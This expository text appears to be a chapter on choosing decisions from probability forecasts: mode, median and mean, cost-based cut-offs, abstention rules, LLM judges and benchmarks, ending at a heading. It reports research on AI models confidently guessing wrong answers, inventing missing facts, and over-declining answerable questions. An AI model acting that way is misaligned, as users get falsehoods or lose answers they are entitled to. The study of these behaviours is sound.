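| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Running total | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The mode is 1. The *median*, the grade at which the running total of the probabilities first reaches one half, is 3. The *mean*, the probability-weighted average grade, is 2.9. The same forecast can therefore justify reporting the lowest grade or the middle one, although the examiner has only a 10% chance of giving a 3.

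### The loss that makes each one best

The next table shows the expected loss from reporting each grade under zero-one loss, absolute loss (the number of grades the reported grade is off by) and squared loss (the square of that number).

| Grade reported | Zero-one loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.60** | 1.90 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | **1.60** | **3.00** |
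| 4 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 7.40 |

Zero-one loss favours the mode, as always, and the other two favour a 3.

The median grade always minimizes expected absolute loss. Moving from grade $k$ to $k+1$ adds one step of error if the true grade is $k$ or lower, and removes one step if it is higher. The move reduces expected loss as long as $P(Y \le k)$ is below 1/2, so the best choice is the first grade at which the cumulative probability reaches 1/2, which is the median.

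Squared loss leads to the mean. If $\mu$ is the mean and $a$ is the number reported, then

$$E[(Y-a)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu - a)^2.$$

The variance doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is $\mu$, or the nearest whole grade if fractions aren't allowed. In the example the variance is 2.99, and reporting 3 instead of 2.9 adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error.

*On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2017) describes absolute error as the most commonly used loss for ordered labels, so common that some authors call it the ordinal regression loss. Anyone who evaluates a grader by absolute error should take the median of each forecast, since taking the mode will usually make the grader look worse than its probabilities warrant.

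Taking the mean, unlike taking the median, requires assuming that the numbers on the scale are real quantities. If a 5 were so much better than a 4 that it should count as 10, the mean in the example would rise to 4.4 and the nearest grade would be 4. The median would still be 3, because it depends only on the order of the grades.

Qiao (2015), in *Noncrossing Ordinal Classification*, recommends the median for ordered classes and illustrates it with the task of guessing whether an American voter lives in a Republican, swing or Democratic state. Far fewer people live in swing states, so "swing" rarely has the highest probability. Qiao suggests asking instead whether the voter is more likely than not to live in a Democratic state, and whether she is more likely than not to live in a Republican one. If both answers are no, the prediction is "swing".

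With three ordered outcomes, the median is the middle one whenever neither extreme has a probability above one half. Choosing the median therefore brings back many missing middle outcomes, but it can also produce too many. A voter with probabilities of 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48 would count as a swing-state voter, although there is only a 4% chance that she is one. If 100 essays all had the forecast in the example, they would all get a 3, when examiners would give about ten of them that grade. Choosing the median keeps the average error small, although it doesn't reproduce the spread of grades.

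### Where to put the cut-off between two classes

With two classes there is no middle, but an argmax decision can still remove one of the classes. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy for a patient whose probability of cancer is $p$. A false positive (an unnecessary biopsy) costs $a$, and a false negative (a missed cancer) costs $b$. As with the umbrella, the better choice is the one with the lower expected cost, which is $a(1-p)$ with the biopsy and $bp$ without it. The doctor should therefore order the biopsy when

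$$p \ge \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5 and the rule is the argmax decision. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the cut-off is 1/20, or 0.05. The formula also works in reverse. The 20% cut-off for heart disease risk mentioned earlier makes sense if failing to treat someone who goes on to develop the disease is four times as bad as treating someone who doesn't.

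A cut-off of 0.5 never flags a class whose probability stays below one half. Imagine 1,000 patients for whom a calibrated model gives these probabilities of cancer:

| Probability of cancer | Patients | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 20 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, no one gets a biopsy. This is the right decision for 949 of the 1,000 patients, but all 51 cancers go undetected. With a cut-off of 0.05, 200 patients get a biopsy, which finds 35 of the cancers and is unnecessary for the other 165 patients. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 19, lowering the cut-off reduces the weighted total of errors from 969 to 469. Giving everyone a biopsy would bring the total to 949, so the model's probabilities are useful even though none of them reaches 0.5.

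*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (Gao, Parameswaran and Peng, 2017) proves that the guarantee for calibrated models described earlier applies to this cut-off, even if the probabilities are wrong for individual cases. This matters because, as the paper also proves, no test on a sample of data can reliably establish that a model's individual probabilities are close to the truth when the same case almost never appears twice. In the paper's simulation of sorting documents by topic, a standard model's probabilities had large errors for individual documents but were almost perfectly calibrated.

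Miscalibration harms a decision only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the cut-off. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can fix this either by correcting the probabilities and keeping the cut-off, or by keeping the probabilities and moving the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off for calibrated probabilities is 0.05, and cancer occurs in 5% of the patients to whom a model gives a probability of 0.12, then the cut-off for that model should be 0.12. Moving the cut-off works only if the true rate never falls as the model's probability rises.

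The same reasoning applies to ordered grades. If the penalty is $a$ for each step of grading too high and $b$ for each step of grading too low, moving up from grade $k$ is worthwhile as long as the probability of a higher grade, $P(Y > k)$, is at least $a/(a+b)$. Equal penalties give the median grade, and a higher penalty for grading too low pushes the reported grade upwards.

### When a medical grade goes missing

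In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Mild disease shows only as tiny bulges in the vessels, so a program that grades photographs of the eye can easily confuse it with no disease. One way to check such a program is to calculate its *recall* for each grade, the share of true cases of that grade that it labels correctly. If recall for mild disease is close to zero, the cause could be the decision rule or a model that can't recognise mild disease, and recall alone doesn't show which.

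Two hypothetical graders show the difference. Both grade the same 1,000 photographs, of which 700 show no disease, 100 show mild disease and 200 show moderate or worse disease. Both graders are calibrated. Each sorts the photographs into groups and gives every photograph in a group the same probabilities.

| | Photographs | None | Mild | Moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A, healthy group | 620 | 600 | 15 | 5 |
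| Grader A, borderline group | 200 | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Grader A, advanced group | 180 | 10 | 5 | 165 |
| Grader B, healthy group | 800 | 688 | 96 | 16 |
| Grader B, advanced group | 200 | 12 | 4 | 184 |

Mild disease is not the most probable grade in any group, so argmax decisions give both graders a recall of zero for it. For grader A, the decision rule causes this, because most of the mild cases are in its borderline group. The grades in that group have probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the median is "mild". Using the median raises grader A's recall for mild disease from zero to 80% and lowers the total number of correct labels only from 855 to 845.

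For grader B, the problem comes from the model. The median of its healthy group is still "none". A cut-off of 0.10 would label all 800 photographs in that group as mild, which would catch 96 of the 100 mild cases, but only 12% of those labels would be correct. No rule based on grader B's probabilities can do better, because grader B gives healthy and mildly diseased eyes the same forecast. With argmax decisions, grader B gets more labels right than grader A, 872 against 855.

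Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the losses from an imperfect model in a similar way for decisions between two options. Better calibration or a better cut-off can remove one part. The other part, which they link to *grouping loss*, arises because the model gives the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Only a better model or more information about each case can reduce it. They give ways to estimate both parts from data, and in tests on language tasks they could use the estimates to identify when further training was worthwhile. Researchers can't do this analysis on a medical study that publishes only its final labels. To find out why a grade is missing, they need to know what probability the model gave that grade in cases that truly had it, and whether that probability was higher than in other cases.

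### Choosing by expected utility when one grade dominates

The language system described in *UO-FIE* (Xiao, 2026) seems to have had both problems. Xiao built it for a competition in which systems read a Chinese passage and rate, on nine ordered grades, how firmly the passage presents an event as true or false. An exact answer earns 1 point, a miss by one grade earns 0.9545, a miss by two earns 0.6827, and anything further off earns nothing.

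These scores define a utility for every pair of predicted and true grades, so a system can directly choose the grade with the highest expected utility. For the essay forecast at the start of this section, the competition's scoring would give an expected 0.77 points for reporting a 3 and 0.52 for reporting the mode.

Xiao compared three decision rules on the same model outputs. Rounding the mean to the nearest grade achieved 99.24% of the score from expected-utility selection, and argmax achieved 97.39%. The order is what the theory predicts, but the differences are small. This competition penalizes near misses so lightly that the mode often gets almost full credit.

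The bigger difficulty was the training data. Of the 566 labelled examples, 363 (64.1%) had the same grade, which was for events that the passage most firmly presents as true, and several of the middle grades had fewer than ten examples each. Always predicting the dominant grade would have scored an average of 0.7652 points per example, and several of Xiao's early models predicted almost nothing else. Xiao warns that a model trained on so few examples, so unevenly spread across grades, can learn to favour the common grade too strongly, which would distort expected-utility selection.

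The system Xiao entered therefore departed from plain expected-utility selection. It reduced the probability of each grade according to how common that grade was in the training data, calculated the mean, and converted the mean to a grade using cut-offs tuned on examples held back from training. It scored 0.8316 and came first among the systems with extra training for the task. A separate system of Xiao's, which combined five answers from Google's Gemini models without extra training, scored 0.8450 and came third in its category.

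Some adjustment for common grades would have been necessary even with perfect probabilities. The competition averaged the scores within each grade and then across the nine grades, so each example of a rare grade counted for more than an example of a common one. If $\pi_i$ is the share of cases with true grade $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is the score for predicting $j$ when the truth is $i$, the best prediction is the $j$ that maximizes

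$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}\, S_{ij}.$$

Plain expected-utility selection omits the division by $\pi_i$, so it optimizes a different average. Xiao presents the adjustment as a correction for biased probabilities, but it also brings the decision closer to the competition's scoring, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

The adjustment didn't make the middle grades easy to identify. In a later analysis using reference labels that Xiao had prepared separately, recall was 23% to 29% for the five middle grades, compared with 43% for the lowest grade and 60% for the highest. The system often confused the middle grades with neighbouring ones, but it did predict them, so the decision rule hadn't removed them. Most of those errors were small, and the middle grades still had average scores of 0.77 to 0.87.

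### Language models as judges

Researchers often use one language model as a judge to grade another's answers. The judge assigns a probability to each possible score, such as the numbers from 1 to 9, and the usual method keeps only the most probable score. An alternative is to calculate the mean score, weighting each score by its probability.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the mean against the mode on four judge models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers, which people had already identified. It earned one point for a correct choice and half a point for a tie. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same models and data under different instructions, but some of the gains were substantial. When the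 judges scored each answer separately and without first writing out their reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on the larger test set from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

Most of that gain came from breaking ties. The mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those pairs, the mean picked the better answer about 70% of the time, while a tie counts as 50%. In the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. The discarded probabilities therefore contain useful information, but the result doesn't show that the mean is a much better grade when a whole number is required. Rounding the mean reduced GPT-4o's gain from 4.0 points to 1.2 and Llama's from 7.1 to 2.8. On the smaller test set, GPT-4o's rounded mean did very slightly worse than its mode.

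A finer scale improves the accuracy of the rounded mean but not necessarily that of the mode. When the scale ran from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's accuracy with the mode fell to 81.7%, while its accuracy with the rounded mean rose to 86.5%. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to round numbers. In one test on this scale, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five 18 times the probability of the number next to it. The most probable score may therefore be 85 or 90 just because people write those numbers more often.

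Ties also help to explain why a judge's scores can contradict its own rankings. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two methods disagreed in 23.32% of pairs. *TrustJudge* proves that different score distributions can have the same mode but different means. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. Taking the most probable score gives both answers a 4, but their means are 4.4 and 3.6, and a direct comparison would probably favour the first.

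Using the mean and a 100-point scale reduced disagreements to 14.89%. Using the mean on the original five-point scale gave about three quarters of that improvement with Llama-3.1-70B but less than half with GPT-4o. Part of the improvement follows from how disagreement is defined, because two equal scores count as a disagreement whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and means are rarely equal.

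Direct comparisons can also contradict one another, for example when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so researchers usually ask twice with the order reversed and record a tie if the two verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* still takes the most probable verdict, but only after adding up the probabilities from both orders. With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the share of five-answer groups containing a contradiction from 15.22% to 4.40%. Wang, Zhang and Choi found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. Combining the probabilities before taking the mode raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, and taking the mean instead of the mode gave 73.2%.

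Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested scoring methods with six small judge models on summaries, dialogue, translations and other texts. They call the most probable score "hard" and the mean "soft". Soft scores agreed better with human ratings in most of the usable tests. They also trained a program to combine the six judges' scores. Its average rank correlation with human ratings (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.263 with only hard scores, 0.310 with only soft scores and 0.367 with both. Hard scores evidently contained some information that soft scores lacked.

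All of these methods depend on the judge spreading its probability over several scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking a judge to explain its reasoning first concentrated its probabilities, because the score then followed from a single line of argument. This left the mean and the mode nearly the same. When judges scored answers one at a time, omitting the explanation improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. For judges that always reason before answering, running the judge several times and averaging the scores might help, but the study didn't test this.

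### When opinion is split between the ends

A mean can be a score that almost nobody would give. If 40% of readers would give an essay a 1 and 30% would give it a 5, reporting the mean of 2.9 makes the essay sound mediocre, when readers disagree strongly about it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, scores on a three-point scale that are split evenly between 1 and 3 have the same mean as scores that are all 2.

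The objection is correct if the goal is to describe opinion, but it also applies to the mode. Reporting a 1 leaves out the readers who would give a 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mode and the mean with the spread of human ratings for 1,000 answers. They measured how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. For helpfulness, GPT-4o's mode was off by 0.218, its mean by 0.221, and its full set of probabilities by 0.188. The full set also came closest for the other four qualities tested, such as correctness and coherence. On a different data set, where people had chosen between two answers, it gave little or no advantage.

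Even a judge's full set of probabilities doesn't reliably show how much people disagree, since the judge may be uncertain about an answer that people agree on. In the same study, GPT-4o's uncertainty was only weakly related to how much people disagreed about helpfulness and correctness, and unrelated to how much they disagreed about complexity and length.

If the purpose is to make a decision, a middle grade isn't wrong just because few people would choose it. A 3 is the best single grade to report for the essay if the harm grows with the size of the error, but a poor one if a middle grade is hardly better than a completely wrong one. Suppose an exact grade earns 1 point, a miss by one grade earns half a point and anything further off earns nothing. The expected score is then 0.20 for reporting a 3 and 0.425 for reporting a 1, which is the highest of the five. Expected-utility selection would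 choose the mode in this case because a compromise would satisfy neither camp.

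## Declining to answer

When readers disagree about an essay as sharply as in the last example, a grader can leave it unmarked and pass it to a colleague instead of reporting a 1, a 3 or a 5. Abstaining is often the most sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but always picking the most probable answer rules it out.

### Why "I don't know" never comes first

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a person it has almost no information about. Its forecast might give 1 January a probability of 0.01 and every other date a little less than 0.003. The argmax decision is 1 January, which has a 99% chance of being wrong. Like the hedge described earlier, "I don't know" isn't a state of the world, so the forecast gives it no probability and the rule can't choose it. The rule therefore returns a date however low the top probability falls.

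In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Language models can select "I don't know" because they choose among pieces of text, and that phrase has a probability of its own. But the probability that those words come next depends on the wording of the request as well as on how uncertain the answer is. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, although the questions and the models' knowledge were the same.

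### When declining is the better choice

The standard rule for declining goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. It adds to zero-one loss the option of declining, at a cost of $d$. Giving the most probable answer, with probability $p$, still has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so answering is better when

$$1 - p < d, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - d.$$

Under Chow's rule, the model still selects the most probable answer, but gives it only if its probability exceeds a threshold. If the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for an error, the threshold is 0.8. With two possible answers, the top probability is at least 0.5, so the model should never decline if the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for an error.

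Kalai and colleagues state the same rule as a scoring system for tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence the examiner wants. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects to gain from answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t$. The $-pt$ terms cancel, which leaves $p > t$. In Chow's terms, the loss from declining is $1-t$.

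If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 by mistake.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. If $t$ were 0.5, the penalty would be 1 point and the expected score would be 0.2, so the model should answer.

The next table shows the results of three policies on 100 questions. A calibrated model assigns its answer a 95% probability of being correct on 40 of them, 70% on another 30 and 30% on the remaining 30.

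| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 0 | **68** | 36 | −28 |
| Answer if over 50% sure | 59 | 11 | 30 | 59 | **48** | 26 |
| Answer if over 75% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | **32** |

Each policy is best under one of the penalties. The most cautious policy also withholds 30 answers that would have been right, even though the model's probabilities are perfect.

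### One output, three decisions

Chow's rule needs a trustworthy probability. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, examines what can happen without one. Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text. Porcedda built Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 true-or-false items whose exact probabilities follow from their construction, such as a statement about one object drawn from 800 of one kind and 200 of another. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 0.236 when it had to choose between "true" and "false", and by 0.114 when it could use a ten-step scale from "completely false" to "completely true".

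Porcedda found that the pattern of errors looks as if Jev divides its probability among true, false and unresolved, and the forced choice drops the unresolved part. In one example, the three parts are 0.400, 0.233 and 0.367. Dropping the 0.367 and scaling the other two to sum to 1 gives "true" a probability of 0.400/0.633, or 0.632.

Now suppose that an automated system has to act on the statement, for instance by approving a transaction if it is true. Acting wrongly costs 100, acting rightly costs nothing, and deferring to a person costs 45. By Chow's rule the system should act only if one of the two possibilities has a probability above 0.55. What it does depends on how it reads Jev's output:

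| Reading | Probability of "true" | Loss from acting on "true" | Loss from acting on "false" | Loss from deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.632 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act on "true" |
| Corrected output | 0.400 | 60 | 40 | 45 | Act on "false" |
| Unresolved part kept separate | 0.400 to 0.767 | 60 at worst | 76.7 at worst | 45 | Defer |

Keeping the unresolved 0.367 separate leaves open how much of it belongs to "true" and how much to "false". The statement is still either true or false, so the probability of "true" could range from 0.400, if all of the unresolved probability belongs to "false", to 0.767, if all of it belongs to "true". Porcedda then finds each action's worst loss within that range and chooses the action whose worst loss is smallest. That action is deferring, because its loss is 45 whatever the probability is.

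A plain average would usually not lead to deferral here. Expected loss changes linearly with the probability, so averaging it over a range of probabilities gives the same result as using their mean. If every value between 0.400 and 0.767 is equally plausible, the mean is about 0.583, and acting on "true" has an expected loss of 41.7, which is less than the 45 from deferring. Averaging favours deferral only if the mean lies between 0.45 and 0.55, which requires assigning between 14% and 41% of the unresolved probability to "true".

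The deferral is therefore a debatable precaution. The bottom of the range, 0.400, is also Porcedda's corrected estimate, and someone who trusted that estimate would act on "false". There is some reason not to trust it fully, since the corrected probabilities were still off by 0.12 on average. But a worst-case rule can be too cautious. With a range of 0.54 to 1, it would also lead to deferral, because the expected loss from acting on "true" could be as high as 46, even though it is only 23 at the middle of the range. Porcedda adds that the results don't prove that Jev has a hidden third truth value.

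### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models have no penalty for a wrong answer, which corresponds to $t = 0$. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, because it always scores zero, while any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still rank below a fair answer with factual errors.

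Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave them the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks ahead on accuracy, but it stays ahead when wrong answers are penalized only if the penalty is less than about a twelfth of the credit for a right answer. When both models were told to always guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had been declining questions it had very little chance of getting right.

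Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. But it lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

They argue that this incentive explains why models still guess after training meant to reduce errors. The proof shows that guessing maximizes the score, but it doesn't show that models guess because developers pay attention to scores. The best evidence for this second claim comes from studies of how training changes abstention.

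### What training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The main measure was recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined to answer or pointed out the problem.

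Model size made little difference to abstention, with nearly the same average recall for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of the reasoning training. Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length made its answers more accurate but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

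Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The early stages mostly improved abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument, since declining earns no reward. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that the reward caused the drop, but they didn't test training that gave credit for abstaining.

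The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their output but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution, but their output doesn't reflect this. Better probabilities alone wouldn't help in such cases, because the final step doesn't use the uncertainty already present.

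### How often current models decline

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Recent models differ widely in how often they decline, even when they come from the same developer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time. The Gemini models abstained 6.0% to 6.4% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%.

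The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response. Abstention rose by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, a statistically significant increase for only two of the eight models. Even ChatGPT Astra must therefore have chosen a wrong option at least a quarter of the time, and the two ChatGPT 5.6 models more than 88% of the time. How often a model abstained evidently depended much more on its general tendency to abstain than on whether a right answer was available.

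Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, measures how often models answer wrongly when they should have declined. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

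The test also reports a net score, which counts a wrong answer as −1 and a refusal as 0. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These figures are enough to work out roughly how two of the models responded, and how they would score under other penalties:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
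|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | **68** | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | **54** | **45** |

When Claude Fable 5.1 couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 69% of the time. It is still the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

Anthropic similarly found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

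Most benchmarks reward guessing, which creates the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. The low error rates of the Gemini 4 models show that developers can still train models to decline.

### The cost of declining too often

A low error rate doesn't make a model useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but a model that declined every question would never make an error. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, but since its net score was not among the top three, it must have been right on fewer than half of the questions and left about half or more without a full answer.

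In Moon's experiment, small models withheld most of their right answers when they were allowed to abstain. When they had to answer everything, they were right on about 47 of every 100 questions. With the "I abstain" line and a stated threshold of 50%, they answered only 7, about 6 of them correctly, so they withheld roughly 41 right answers. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, which a cautious model should withhold, but most of the loss was avoidable. Moon also tested a rule outside the model that estimated the chance that each answer was right and released the answer only if that chance exceeded 50%. It released answers to 46 of every 100 questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the rule earned about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 for the models' own decisions.

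The models hardly used the threshold they were given. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered their abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have stayed the same or risen. Larger models respond more to the threshold, but not accurately. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Models also make the opposite error of answering too often. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how their answers would be scored. The models generally declined more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining everything.

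Kirichenko and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When models declined in their tests, they were usually right to, and a system prompt describing when to abstain made them decline more unanswerable questions without declining many more answerable ones. But the share of refusals that are justified depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, 95% of its refusals are justified. If only one question in 20 is unanswerable, just under half of its refusals are justified. People who mostly ask answerable questions would therefore find that a much larger share of refusals are needless than a benchmark suggests.

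One weakness of an outside rule like Moon's is that it needs questions with known answers to convert a model's confidence into a reliable probability. When Moon worked out this conversion on one set of questions and applied the rule to a harder set at a 75% threshold, the rule did worse than declining every question. Training a model to follow the threshold was fragile too. One trained model answered 1% of questions at that threshold, but more than 90% when the prompt also included an instruction to reply in a few words.

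### What fixes the right threshold

The right threshold depends on what each result is worth to the person who asked. If a right answer is worth $r$, a wrong one $w$ and no answer $a$, answering is better when

$$p > \frac{a - w}{r - w}.$$

A more harmful error raises the threshold, and so does a better alternative to the model's answer. If declining sends the question to an expert who replies within a minute, $a$ is close to $r$ and the model should answer only when it is nearly certain. If declining leaves someone with nothing in an emergency, $a$ may be barely above $w$, and even a doubtful answer is worth giving. (A system that can ask a question before it acts has another way to raise $a$.)

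Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with every confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Their examples show how far apart suitable thresholds can be, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does much less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the penalty in each test question, so that a single model can answer more or less readily depending on the stakes. They concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so in ordinary use the developer or the model has to estimate it.

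A model can also meet a high confidence threshold by giving a less specific answer. Someone who is 20% sure that a birthday is 30 September may be 90% sure that it is in autumn. With a threshold of 75%, the exact date is too uncertain to give, but "in autumn" meets the threshold and may be all that the person asking needs. Right-or-wrong grading usually gives that answer no credit either.

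## The most probable sentence in text generation

A sentence is a long series of choices, and the most probable series can look nothing like the ones that usually occur. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical series includes about 40 tails.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is the more probable result of every toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads. But its probability is only $0.6^{100}$, or about 6.5 in $10^{23}$. About 97% of the time, the number of heads is between 50 and 70.

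| | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of getting any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Exactly 60 heads | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences have 60 heads that 60 is the most probable number of heads, and a sensible forecast. The most probable option therefore depends on how the question groups the possibilities.

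### Typical sequences

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the same coin to explain the *typical set*, a term from information theory for the sequences one would expect to see. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so rarer outcomes carry more. Heads carries 0.74 bits and tails 1.32, and the average per toss, known as the *entropy*, is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97. A sequence $y$ of $T$ tosses belongs to the typical set if its own average is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the entropy $H$:

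$$\left| -\frac{1}{T}\log_2 p(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon.$$

With a margin of 0.06, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. The sequence of 100 heads averages 0.74 bits per toss, so it is well outside the set. For any margin, however small, the typical set holds nearly all the probability once the number of tosses is large enough.

The theorem assumes a process that runs indefinitely with unchanging statistics, so it applies to sentences only by analogy, because sentences end. But written text also mixes predictable words with surprising ones. A long passage that used the most predictable word at each point would resemble the sequence of 100 heads, because each word would be reasonable but the complete lack of surprises would be very unusual.

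### Searching for the most probable text

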